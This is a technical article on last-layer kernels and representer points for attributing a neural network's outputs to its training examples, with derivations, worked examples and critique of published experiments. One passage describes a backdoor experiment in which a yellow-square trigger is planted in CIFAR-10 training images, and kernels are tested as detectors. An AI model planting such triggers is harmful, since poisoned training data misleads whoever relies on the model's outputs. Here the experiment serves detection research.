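# Last-layer feature kernels for explaining a neural network's predictions through its training examples

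## What a last-layer kernel is and what explanation by training examples asks

A neural network that classifies images or text learns from a training set of thousands or millions of examples with the right answers attached. One way to explain a particular output is to pick out the training examples that bear on it. If a network labels a photograph "rhino", the explanation might be a handful of training photographs of rhinos, plus a few of elephants whose resemblance to the photograph lowered the score. Last-layer kernels are among the tools that need the least computation for this. A last-layer kernel measures how similar two inputs are by comparing the numbers the network computes for each of them just before its final step. Because that step is simple arithmetic, the same comparison can also be used to write the output as a weighted sum over training examples.

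### Features, logits and probabilities

Most classifiers split into two parts. The larger part passes the input $x$ through layer after layer until it reaches the last hidden layer, whose activations form a list of $d$ numbers. This list is the feature vector $f(x)$, and its entries are the features. The smaller part is a single linear layer. It multiplies the features by a matrix $W$, which has one row per class, and usually adds a constant for each class:

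$$z(x) = W f(x) + b$$

The entries of $z(x)$ are the logits, one score per class. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the prediction depends only on the differences between logits. Explaining why one logit is high is therefore not enough to explain why the network is confident.

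ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, its matrix $W$ holds only 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters, so nearly everything the network has learned is in $f$.

### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a symmetric function $k(x, x')$ of two inputs whose Gram matrices are all positive semi-definite. The Gram matrix of a finite list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the $n \times n$ table of values $k(x_i, x_j)$. It is positive semi-definite if the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i, x_j)$ is never negative, whatever numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$ we choose. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) restates the standard result that a function $k$ is a kernel exactly when some map sends inputs to vectors so that $k(x, x')$ equals the inner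 product of the vectors for $x$ and $x'$.

The last-layer kernel starts from the vectors:

$$k(x, x') = f(x) \cdot f(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x)\, f_j(x')$$

It meets the condition automatically, because the double sum above equals the squared length of $\sum_i c_i f(x_i)$. Many authors prefer a version that divides out the lengths of the two vectors and keeps only the angle between them:

$$k_{\cos}(x, x') = \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x')}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(x') \rVert}$$

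The choice between the plain inner product and the cosine can change which training image ranks as most similar. Suppose a network has two features, and a test image has the feature vector (1, 1). Training image A has (4, 0) and training image B has (1, 1). The inner product with the test image is 4 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks higher because its vector is longer. The cosine is about 0.71 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher.

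A kernel machine is a model that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples and adding up the results:

$$g_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{c,i}\, k(x, x_i) + b_c$$

Here $\alpha_{c,i}$ is the weight of example $i$ for class $c$. With the last-layer kernel, $f(x)$ factors out of the sum, leaving a linear layer with weight vector $\sum_i \alpha_{c,i} f(x_i)$. A linear layer on the features can therefore be written as a kernel machine on the last-layer kernel, as long as its weight vector is a linear combination of training features. This equivalence is the basis for explaining outputs with this kernel. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, use such kernel machines as surrogates for the network. They define an example's share of a logit as its weight times its similarity to the input, plus an equal portion of the constant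 $b_c$, so that the shares add up to the surrogate's logit.

The cosine form matches the network's logits a little less closely. It divides every sum by $\lVert f(x) \rVert$, which varies between test inputs, so a cosine kernel machine can reproduce the order of the logits (ignoring the constants) and still differ from the network in confidence.

### Three meanings of "which examples explain this output?"

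Explaining a prediction through training examples can mean finding which examples appear in a sum that equals the network's output, and how large each one's term is. We can test such an explanation by computing the sum for many inputs and comparing it with the network's output. But agreement doesn't settle which examples matter. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ResNet-18 has 512 features, so there are many ways to weight the images so that their feature vectors cancel out. Adding any of these weightings to one that works leaves the logits unchanged on every input, but can change the ranking of the examples. We therefore need another criterion to choose the weights.

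It can also be a question about cause, namely which examples would change the output if they had been missing from the training set. Case deletion tests this by removing the examples that a method ranks highest, retraining the network, and measuring how far the prediction moves. An example with a large term in the sum may still have little effect when removed. If a training set contains two copies of the same photograph, both have terms in the sum, perhaps large ones, yet deleting one copy may barely move the output because the network still trains on the other.

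Explaining a prediction through training examples can also mean finding the examples whose features most resemble those of the test input. This reading needs no weights. Experimenters can test it by retrieval, choosing inputs whose relatives in the training set are known beforehand, such as members of the same class or planted examples, and checking whether those relatives rank highest.

The literature doesn't always keep these apart. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, distinguish similar examples, which are closest to an input as the model represents it, from influential instances, which have the highest impact on the model's state. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, group two different methods under the question "What training examples influenced the prediction". Influence functions estimate how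 an output or a loss would shift if an example counted slightly more or less in training, while representer points are the large terms of a sum. Treating those terms as causes requires separate evidence.

Different scores pick different examples. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared three of them on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an image network from 2014: Euclidean distance, influence functions, and the representer value, which is an example's weight times its feature similarity to the test input. In the case the paper plotted, influence and representer value both broadly identified dogs as helpful examples and horses as harmful ones, but they differed on individual images. Some training images had zero influence and a large representer value, and others had a large influence and a small representer value. Euclidean distance was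 a poor guide to class.

Engel and colleagues tested several kernels on a 21-layer convolutional network. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one target class, so that the trained network gave the target label to any image with a square. They then ran two tests. To measure agreement, they fitted a surrogate with each kernel and computed a rank correlation between its probabilities and the network's, where 1 means the same ordering throughout and 0 means no relation. To test retrieval, they used each kernel to find the five training images most similar to each test image, and flagged the test image as tampered with if at least three of the five had the square.

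On clean test images, the last-layer kernel reached a correlation of 0.552, around the middle of the kernels compared. It failed as a detector, with a reported precision of 1.65%. That figure is hard to take literally, because with the reported recall of about 50% and equal numbers of clean and marked test images, precision as usually defined could not be below about a third. Still, every other kernel in the comparison scored above 99% on both measures. A kernel that adds up similarities from several layers had a lower correlation, 0.430, but detected almost perfectly. The contrast between the two is slightly weaker than these figures suggest, because the last-layer surrogate also fell 81 percentage points short of the network's accuracy on the marked images, so its moderate agreement held only on clean inputs. The several-layer result needs no such qualification, and it shows that a kernel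 can be very good at finding the relevant examples while being mediocre at reproducing the outputs.

### Why people use the last layer

The obvious reason to use last-layer features is that they take little computation and storage. The network already computes them in the forward pass that produces a prediction. Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, point out that evaluating the kernel on two inputs takes no more computation than running the network on them. For ResNet-18, the features of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. The neural tangent kernel instead compares the gradients of the output with respect to every parameter, which requires a vector of about 11 million numbers for each image and each logit. Storing these vectors at the same precision would take about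 two terabytes for a single logit, unless one compresses the gradients or recomputes them.

In 2018, Yeh and colleagues timed this on CIFAR-10. Their method took 0.10 seconds on average to score all training examples for one test image, after a one-off fitting step of about 7 seconds. Their implementation of influence functions took 267 seconds per test image, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the mean. These times come from one 2018 implementation, so the ratio between them may not hold for others. Regardless of implementation, once the features are stored, a new explanation needs one forward pass and a batch of inner products.

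Last-layer kernels are also attractive because a network's output is exactly linear in its final features, so this step needs no approximation. Methods that handle the whole network usually rely on approximations, because the network is highly non-linear in its input and most of its parameters. If a sum over examples fails to match the output, the error comes from the weights or the normalisation.

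This exactness applies only to the last step. The training examples also shaped $f$ through all the layers below, but the last-layer kernel treats $f$ as fixed. An example that taught the network to detect stripes gets credit for that only insofar as its own final features resemble those of the test input. Engel and colleagues raise the related worry that networks typically compress information on the way to the final features, and that the discarded information may be useless for classification but still useful for tracing an output to its sources.

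### Where the idea comes from

Last-layer kernel explanations combine two older lines of work. One is the representer theorem of classical kernel methods, which Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola put in a general form in *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (2001). A kernel defines a space of functions, often of infinite dimension. Under mild conditions, the theorem shows that the function in this space that best fits $n$ training examples, with a penalty on the function's size, is a weighted sum of kernel comparisons with those examples. The predictions of such a model therefore already break down by training example.

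The other line is the theory of very wide networks, and it supplied the name "conjugate kernel". The roots go back to Radford Neal, who showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process, a standard probabilistic model that a kernel specifies, as the layer grows infinitely wide. Daniely and colleagues attached a kernel to a broad family of deep architectures in 2016. They proved that in a wide enough network with random weights, the inner product of two inputs' last-layer features comes close to a fixed value that depends only on the architecture and the inputs. One can compute that value layer by layer from the function

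$$\hat\sigma(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\,[\sigma(X)\,\sigma(Y)]$$

where $\sigma$ is the network's activation function and $X$ and $Y$ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$. For the common ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, suitably scaled, $\hat\sigma(0) = 1/\pi$. Two inputs at right angles to each other therefore come out of a single wide random layer with a similarity of about 0.32.

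The 2016 definitions use "dual" for $\hat\sigma$ and its kernel. Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, renamed $\hat\sigma$ the "conjugate activation" and credited the conjugate kernel to the earlier joint work. The conjugate kernel is also called the "neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel", a name from the line of work that began with Neal.

Since then, the term has come to be used more loosely. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) still ties it to random initialisation, as does *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020), which Engel and colleagues cite for the term. But Qadeer and colleagues apply it to networks at any stage, trained or not, and Engel and colleagues compute it on trained ones. More recently, *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) also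 follows the looser usage, taking the Gram matrix of the final layer's features as the conjugate kernel's matrix. The difference matters because explanation is concerned with the trained features, and theorems about random wide networks don't automatically carry over to a trained network of ordinary width, whose features have changed to fit the data.

The idea of looking up similar examples in the last hidden layer is older than any of these names for it. Poché and colleagues credit it to Caruana and colleagues, who proposed measuring Euclidean distance between the last hidden units. In 2018, Yeh and colleagues added the sum over training examples. The classical representer theorem doesn't apply to a deep network, because the network isn't in the function space of a fixed kernel and its training rarely finds the best possible solution. Yeh and colleagues avoided both problems by treating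 only the last layer as the model to explain, and by requiring only that training reach a stationary point in that layer's weights, $W$, with a penalty on their size.

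## Splitting an output into contributions from training examples

The theorem of Yeh and colleagues comes from setting one derivative to zero. Write $f_i$ for the features of training example $x_i$, $f_t$ for those of the test input $x_t$, and $z_i = W f_i$ for the logits of example $i$, leaving out the constant $b$ for now. Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the last layer:

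$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the logits fit the label $y_i$, $\lVert W \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. This kind of penalty is known as an L2 penalty. At a stationary point the derivative of $J$ with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial W} + 2\lambda W = 0$$

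With the features held fixed, $W$ affects the loss on example $i$ only through the logits $W f_i$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}\, f_i^\top$$

which is a column with one entry per class times a row with one entry per feature, and so has the same shape as $W$. Substituting this and solving for $W$:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i f_i^\top, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}$$

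The weight matrix is a sum of training features. Multiplying both sides by $f_t$ turns this into a statement about the output:

$$z(x_t) = W f_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,(f_i \cdot f_t)$$

Each $\alpha_i$ has one entry per class. The entry for class $c$, $\alpha_{c,i}$, is the weight of example $i$ in a kernel machine on the last-layer kernel. Multiplying this weight by the similarity $f_i \cdot f_t$ gives the representer value of example $i$ for class $c$.

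We can bring the constant $b$ back in two ways. We can append a 1 to every feature vector, so that $b$ becomes part of $W$ and the penalty covers it, or we can leave $b$ unpenalised. In the second case, setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero forces the weights for each class to sum to zero over the training set, and $b$ remains as a term that is not attributed to any training example.

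### Three training examples worked through

Take a model with two features, a single output $\theta \cdot f$ and three training examples, and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \tfrac{1}{2}(y_i - \theta \cdot f_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

With this scaling, the factor $2\lambda n$ equals 1, so each example's weight is its residual, the label minus the prediction. Setting the derivative to zero gives $3\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2$ and $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2 = 0$, so $\theta = (0.75, -0.25)$. For a test point with features (2, 1), the output is $1.5 - 0.25 = 1.25$.

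| Example | Features | Label | Prediction | Weight | Similarity to (2, 1) | Contribution | Change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | +0.15 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 |

The weighted features sum to $\theta$, since $0.25\,(1,0) - 0.75\,(0,1) + 0.5\,(1,1) = (0.75, -0.25)$, and the contributions add up to 1.25. Example B has the largest weight in absolute value because the model fits it worst, but it resembles the test point least, and C contributes the most.

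The last column comes from deleting one example and refitting $\theta$ to the other two with the same penalty. The resulting changes in the output don't match the contributions. Deleting C lowers the output by half of C's contribution. Deleting B raises it by only 0.15, although B's contribution was −0.75. B's contribution is larger in size than A's, but deleting B changes the output less than deleting A does. This happens because each weight is a residual, and deleting one example changes the residuals of the others. Without B, the weight of A rises from 0.25 to 0.4 and that of C falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The theorem describes a model that has finished training on all of its examples, not how the model would have turned out with fewer of them.

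### What the theorem needs

The derivation uses the squared form of the penalty. Its derivative is a multiple of $W$ itself, which is what allows us to solve for $W$. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, worked out what happens with other penalties. An L1 penalty, for instance, adds up absolute values and drives many entries of a weight vector $\theta$ to exactly zero. The example weights keep the same form, but the similarity between a training example and the test input becomes

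$$\sum_{j} |\theta_j|\, f_{ij}\, f_{tj}$$

where $f_{ij}$ and $f_{tj}$ are the $j$-th features of the two inputs. Features that the model ignores drop out of the comparison. The plain inner product is thus a consequence of the L2 penalty, and a different penalty on the same features could bring different examples to the top.

The derivation also requires a stationary point, but only with respect to $W$. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for a stationary point of the whole training problem, but their proof doesn't use the derivatives with respect to the lower layers' parameters. So the lower layers don't have to have converged, and the loss doesn't have to be convex in their parameters. The stationary point also doesn't have to be a minimum.

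In $W$ itself, though, the condition is strict. Suppose training stops while the derivative of $J$ is still some non-zero matrix $G$. The same algebra then gives

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i f_i^\top + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\, G$$

and the sum over examples misses the logits by $G f_t / (2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the value that Yeh and colleagues used for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, dividing by $2\lambda$ multiplies the leftover gradient by 500. Ordinary training rarely gets close enough. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the final layer has seldom reached a stationary point when training ends, and expects poor influence estimates from anyone who skips the extra step. That step is to freeze the lower layers and keep training $W$ alone, with a solver that searches for a good step size each time or one that estimates curvature. With frozen features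 and a convex loss such as cross-entropy this is a convex problem, and a small one.

The same algebra applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix. Yeh and colleagues point out that one can cut the network off at a hidden layer with ReLU activation and treat that layer as the output, though their experiments use only the final logits.

### Weights as label minus probability

Classifiers usually train on the softmax cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

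$$L_i = -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) = -z_{y_i}(x_i) + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j(x_i)}$$

Differentiate with respect to the logit of class $c$. The first term gives −1 if $c$ is the label and 0 otherwise, and the second gives $p_c(x_i)$. The weight is therefore

$$\alpha_{c,i} = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[y_i = c] - p_c(x_i)\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y_i = c]$ equals 1 if example $i$ has label $c$ and 0 if not. Apart from the constant in front, it is the label minus the predicted probability.

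Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has the label "dog", and the trained network gives it probability 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for horse and 0.1 for cat. The bracketed terms are then 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. With 50,000 training images and $\lambda = 0.001$, the factor $2\lambda n$ is 100, so the photograph's weights are 0.003 for dog, −0.002 for horse and −0.001 for cat. An example's weights always sum to zero across the classes, so an example that raises some logits must lower others.

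Now suppose the network gives the dog photograph a probability of 0.999 for the right class. The photograph's weight for dog falls to 0.00001, 300 times smaller. Examples that the network fits almost perfectly therefore contribute very little to the sum, even if they are typical of their class or almost identical to the test image.

Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive representer values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory. An excitatory example for the class "rhino" raises the rhino logit of inputs that resemble it, and an inhibitory example lowers that logit for inputs that resemble it. They consider the inhibitory examples the method's main attraction because these help explain why a network did not choose some other class.

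In standard image networks such as VGG and ResNet, a training example's label determines the sign of its representer value. The last features come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative, and neither is the inner product of two feature vectors. The representer value therefore takes its sign from the weight. According to the formula, every training example with the label "rhino" is excitatory for rhino (or contributes nothing), and every other training example is inhibitory. Only the sizes of the values carry information about what the network has learned.

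The decomposition carries over to one other kind of explanation. A sensitivity map marks the pixels whose small changes would alter a logit most, and it consists of the logit's derivatives with respect to the pixels of the test image. Since the logit is a sum over training examples, so is its derivative:

$$\frac{\partial z_c(x_t)}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{c,i}\, \frac{\partial (f_i \cdot f_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

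Yeh and colleagues show this for images of a zebra and a moose. The zebra's map concentrated on its face. Among the four leading training images, the one that showed a zebra's face most clearly had the component map most focused on the head, while the maps of the others focused more on the background. These two examples only illustrate the identity, which is exact.

### Explaining a network that is already trained

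Most networks that people want explained did not finish training at a precise stationary point with an L2 penalty on the last layer. Retraining one with the penalty could produce a network that behaves differently, and explanations of the new network might not hold for the old one. Yeh and colleagues' answer is to keep the features and fit a new last layer that copies the old network's outputs. Let $p^0(x_i)$ be the probabilities of the given network and $p(x_i)$ those of the network with the new layer. The new $W$ minimises

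$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(-\sum_{c} p^0_c(x_i) \log p_c(x_i)\Big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

which is the same cross-entropy as before with the old network's probabilities in the place of the label. The theorem applies without change, and the weights become

$$\alpha_{c,i} = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\Big(p^0_c(x_i) - p_c(x_i)\Big)$$

These weights have an odd meaning. They measure where the refitted layer falls short of the original. An example gets a large weight if the copy is poor there, and none at all if the copy is perfect. A perfect copy on every training example would make all the weights zero, and then $W$ would be zero too, with equal probabilities for every class. Unless the original network had no preferences to begin with, the copy has to contain errors, because the new layer consists of them. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized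 Representers*, prove the same for any kernel and call such a weight the "surrogate derivative". (It is also not the only set of weights that yields the same outputs.)

If the given model has $\theta^0 = (1, -1)$, its outputs on the three earlier examples, A, B and C, are 1, −1 and 0. Refitting with squared loss and the same penalty yields $\theta = (0.5, -0.5)$, with outputs 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The shortfalls, and so the weights, are 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C. For the test point (2, 1), the contributions are 1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to 0.5, while the original model's output is 1. C is the most similar to the test point but contributes nothing, because the refitted model matches the original exactly on C.

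Weakening the penalty brings the refitted outputs closer to the originals. If we make it 100 times weaker, the refitted outputs on A and B are 0.99 and −0.99. The shortfalls are only about 0.01, but the formula divides them by a penalty factor of 0.01 instead of 1, so the weights are 0.99 and −0.99. The copy can match the original as closely as we like while the weights stay a sensible size. Yeh and colleagues found a near-perfect match on VGG-16. But C still gets no weight, however weak we make the penalty.

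The formula also no longer contains the labels. It depends instead on what the network predicts for each training image, so a wrong label affects this explanation only if it changed the network's outputs. The sign of a weight is no longer fixed in advance either, but the penalty tends to make the refitted layer less confident than the original, with too little probability on the original's top class and too much on the others. Training examples therefore tend to be excitatory for the class that the network predicts for them and inhibitory for the rest.

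*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, warns that refitting the last layer yields a different model, whose influences may be unfaithful to the original network. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion*, tested this concern on one CIFAR-10 test image. They refitted a ResNet's last layer at four penalty strengths from 0.00001 to 0.1 and listed the top three training images each time. None of the three images listed at the weakest penalty appeared at any other strength, and no two of the four lists were the same. This is only one test image, but the formula gives reason to expect such changes, because the weights are rescaled errors of the refitted model, and changing the penalty can change which examples that model gets wrong. A user who wants to explain the original network has no obvious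 reason to prefer one strength over another, except that weaker penalties copy its outputs more closely.

### The antelopes that the network took for deer

The best-known result of the 2018 paper comes from Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on it to more than 90% test accuracy and used the refit to find representer points. For a picture of three grizzly bears, the top positive examples were similar pictures of grizzlies, and influence functions gave similar results. For a picture of a rhino, the negative examples included elephants and zebras that looked like it, while influence functions gave no useful examples.

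Yeh and colleagues also found that the network misclassified 15 of the 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for the class "antelope". Those four images contained antelopes, but their labels named another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from such labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside something large. They suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image.

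This is an impressive way to find bad labels, since the method had no information that some pictures of elephants also contained antelopes. The result also makes sense, because an image labelled "elephant" can have a sizeable negative weight for "antelope" only if the refitted layer gives antelope noticeably more probability than the original network did. A visible antelope is a likely reason for that.

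It is weaker as an explanation of the errors. The four images can account for a low antelope logit, but the network chose deer, and pictures of zebras and elephants don't obviously raise the deer logit. Yeh and colleagues also reasoned that the network should make the same error on training images, and found that it misclassified 8 of the 863 training antelopes, 6 of them as deer. But deer look like antelopes, so almost any explanation of the errors would lead to the same prediction. Yeh and colleagues don't report whether the same four images were the most inhibitory for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. They also don't report correcting the four labels and retraining the network, which would have tested the claim directly.

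### Finding flipped labels

Their quantitative test simulated data cleaning. They took the automobiles and horses from CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the training labels, and trained a classifier, which reached a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated user then went through the training images in order of some score, corrected the wrong labels, and retrained the classifier. Ordering the images by the size of each image's weight for its own label recovered about as many flipped labels as ordering them by influence functions, and gave higher test accuracy after retraining. Both did better than a random order. The figures are averages over five random splits.

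The classifier in this experiment was logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, so the result is not evidence about the features of a deep network. It doesn't test the kernel either, because the ranking uses only the weights, not the similarities. For an example's own label, the weight is proportional to 1 minus the probability of that label, so sorting by weight gives the same order as sorting by training loss, starting with the images the model fits worst.

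Later papers repeated the test on deep networks, with mixed results. Sui and colleagues used a ResNet-20 on the same two classes and a recurrent network on film reviews, with 20 to 30% of the labels flipped. Representer weights again clearly beat random order and came close to influence functions. The TracIn paper used a ResNet-56 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that a network trained on clean labels scored highest. The first fifth of the ranking contained fewer than half of the wrong labels with representer weights or last-layer influence functions, and more than 80% with TracIn. TracIn also used only the last layer, but it took gradients from checkpoints throughout training.

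The size of the residuals probably explains much of the gap. The ResNet-56 reached 99.6% accuracy on its training set, wrong labels included. It had memorised most of the errors, which shrank their residuals to almost nothing, so a weight based on the final residual was little help in finding them. Logistic regression with 40% of its labels flipped could not memorise the errors, so their residuals stayed large. The 2018 setting therefore favours the method, and its results are a poor guide to how the method performs on large networks that fit their training data completely.

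### Computing time

The evidence for the speed of representer values is stronger. At the speeds Yeh and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, explaining 1,000 predictions would take under two minutes with representer values, including the refit, and about 74 hours with influence functions. On Animals with Attributes, the refit took 12.4 seconds and each test image took 0.19 seconds, while influence functions took 173 seconds per image. The figures are averages over 50 random test images per dataset.

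Influence functions are slower because each test input requires solving a system of equations that involves the second derivatives of the loss. The 2022 survey describes a later method by Schioppa and colleagues that projects the gradients onto the few directions in which the loss curves most, speeding up influence functions by three to four orders of magnitude. A thousandfold speedup would cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 267 seconds to about 0.27, compared with 0.10 for the representer method.

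## How each training example gets its weight

The penalised fit gives every training example a definite weight, but many other sets of weights would produce exactly the same outputs. Take any list of numbers $v_1, \dots, v_n$, one per training example, for which the weighted features cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i f_i = 0$$

If we add $v_i$ to the weight of each example $i$, the output for a test input with features $f_t$ changes by

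$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,(f_i \cdot f_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i f_i\Big) \cdot f_t = 0$$

Some lists of numbers can be added to the training examples' weights without changing any output, on the training set or anywhere else. These lists make up the null space of the Gram matrix, which is the set of vectors that the matrix multiplies to zero. Tsai and colleagues prove the same result for any kernel in their paper on generalised representers.

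In the three-example model from the previous section, the features of C are the sum of the features of A and B, so multiplying the features of A, B and C by 1, 1 and −1 and adding the results gives zero. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the training examples' weights therefore gives another explanation of the same model. The table shows four of these explanations for the test point (2, 1).

| Weights of A, B, C | Contributions of A, B, C | Output |
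|---|---|---|
| 0.25, −0.75, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.75, 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.75, −0.25, 0 | 1.5, −0.25, 0 | 1.25 |
| 1, 0, −0.25 | 2, 0, −0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0, −1, 0.75 | 0, −1, 2.25 | 1.25 |

The top row holds the penalised weights, under which C contributes the most. Adding 0.5·(1, 1, −1) gives the second row, where C contributes nothing. In the third row, C is the only example that lowers the output. All four rows describe the same $\theta$, so they have the same outputs and the same penalty, and we can't use either to decide which row is right.

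With $n$ examples and $d$ features, the null space has at least $n - d$ dimensions. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, that is at least 49,488 dimensions for each class, so at most 512 of the 50,000 degrees of freedom in a class's weights affect any output. The neural tangent kernel of the same network compares far longer vectors, so it need not have a null space on a dataset of this size.

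The literature has several rules for picking one set of weights.

### Weights from a fitted copy

Different sets of weights can give the same function. Tsai and colleagues prefer the set from the penalised fit, which they call the "surrogate derivative", because each of its weights measures how sensitive the loss is to the fitted model's prediction for that example. This gives the weights a meaning, but it doesn't make the other sets wrong.

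When a model can't fit every training label, weakening the penalty can make the weights very large. In the three-example model, any linear prediction for C is the sum of the predictions for A and B. The labels of A and B add up to 0 but the label of C is 1, so no $\theta$ fits all three. If we make the penalty 100 times weaker, the errors stay at about a third each, but the formula for the weights divides them by a penalty factor of 0.01. The weights become about −32, −34 and 34. For the test point (2, 1), the contributions are about −64, −34 and 101, which add up to an output of 1.99 before rounding. The weights are almost entirely a multiple of (−1, −1, 1), and adding any multiple of this vector to the weights changes no prediction.

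Fitting a copy of an existing linear layer avoids the problem because the outputs to copy are already linear in the features, so a weak penalty leaves only tiny errors. With squared loss, the rule then gives the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that produce the same copy. This is why the weights in the earlier refit approached 1, −1 and 0 instead of growing without limit. Cross-entropy compares probabilities, which aren't linear in the features, so the weights no longer have exactly the smallest sum of squares.

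### Weights from the network's own errors

Another rule takes less computation because it skips the fit. It weights each example by the derivative of the loss at the network's own output, which for cross-entropy is the label minus the network's probability. Tsai and colleagues call this weight the "target derivative" and show that influence functions use the same weights with a different kernel, which accounts for the curvature of the loss.

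If the network's last layer is at a stationary point of the L2-penalised loss, these weights equal the penalised weights up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the weighted sum may be far from the network's output.

Tsai and colleagues justify the approximation on the grounds that a fitted copy predicts almost the same as the network, and a large network predicts almost the same as its training labels. I don't think this is enough, because the weights are themselves these small differences. The fitted copy's weights measure the gap between the network and the copy, while the target derivative measures the gap between the label and the network. The two sets of weights can therefore rank the examples differently even when both gaps are tiny.

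The two methods can give very different weights, as they do for the model $\theta^0 = (1, -1)$ from the previous section. Its outputs on A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, and the labels are 1, −1 and 1. The target derivative gives the three examples weights of 0, 0 and 1, whereas the fitted copy gave them 0.5, −0.5 and 0. For the test point (2, 1), the sum using the target derivative's weights is 3, while the model's output is 1.

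### Weights added up during training

Both of these rules look only at the end of training, when a network that fits its data has almost no errors left. Tsai and colleagues also propose adding up an example's errors over the whole run:

$$\alpha_i = -\sum_{t\,:\,i \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{t}$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch of examples that the optimiser uses at step $t$, $|B_t|$ is its size and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The results are called "tracking representers". An image with a wrong label keeps a large weight under this rule even if the network later memorises it, because the sum still includes the network's early errors on it.

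When the features stay fixed, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the training features to the last layer, and $\alpha_i$ is the total amount of $f_i$ added. If the layer also starts at zero, the weighted sum over examples equals the trained model's output.

Even so, the weights can depend on when training stops. Suppose we train the three-example model without a penalty, adding 0.25 times each example's error times its features at every step. The predictions settle at 4/3, −2/3 and 2/3, with errors of −1/3, −1/3 and 1/3. $\theta$ then stops changing, but the errors keep adding to the weights. Another 100 steps shift the weights by about −8.3, −8.3 and 8.3 without changing any prediction. This mostly doesn't happen in a network that fits all its labels, because its errors shrink towards zero.

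As a shortcut in their experiments, Tsai and colleagues took the weights from the real network's errors against the labels, recorded during ordinary training while its features were still changing. Combining these weights with a kernel from the end of training no longer reproduces the output exactly, but it gave the best results of the three rules in their deletion tests. The rule can't be applied to a finished model without a log of its training errors. In that case, Tsai and colleagues recommend the target derivative.

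### Weights fitted freely to the labels

Engel and colleagues treat the weights as the parameters of a new classifier. They compute the similarities between training examples, then train one weight per example and class, plus a constant per class, to minimise cross-entropy on the original labels. CIFAR-10 requires 500,000 weights, but with the last-layer kernel these weights can only produce functions that a matrix of 5,120 numbers could also produce.

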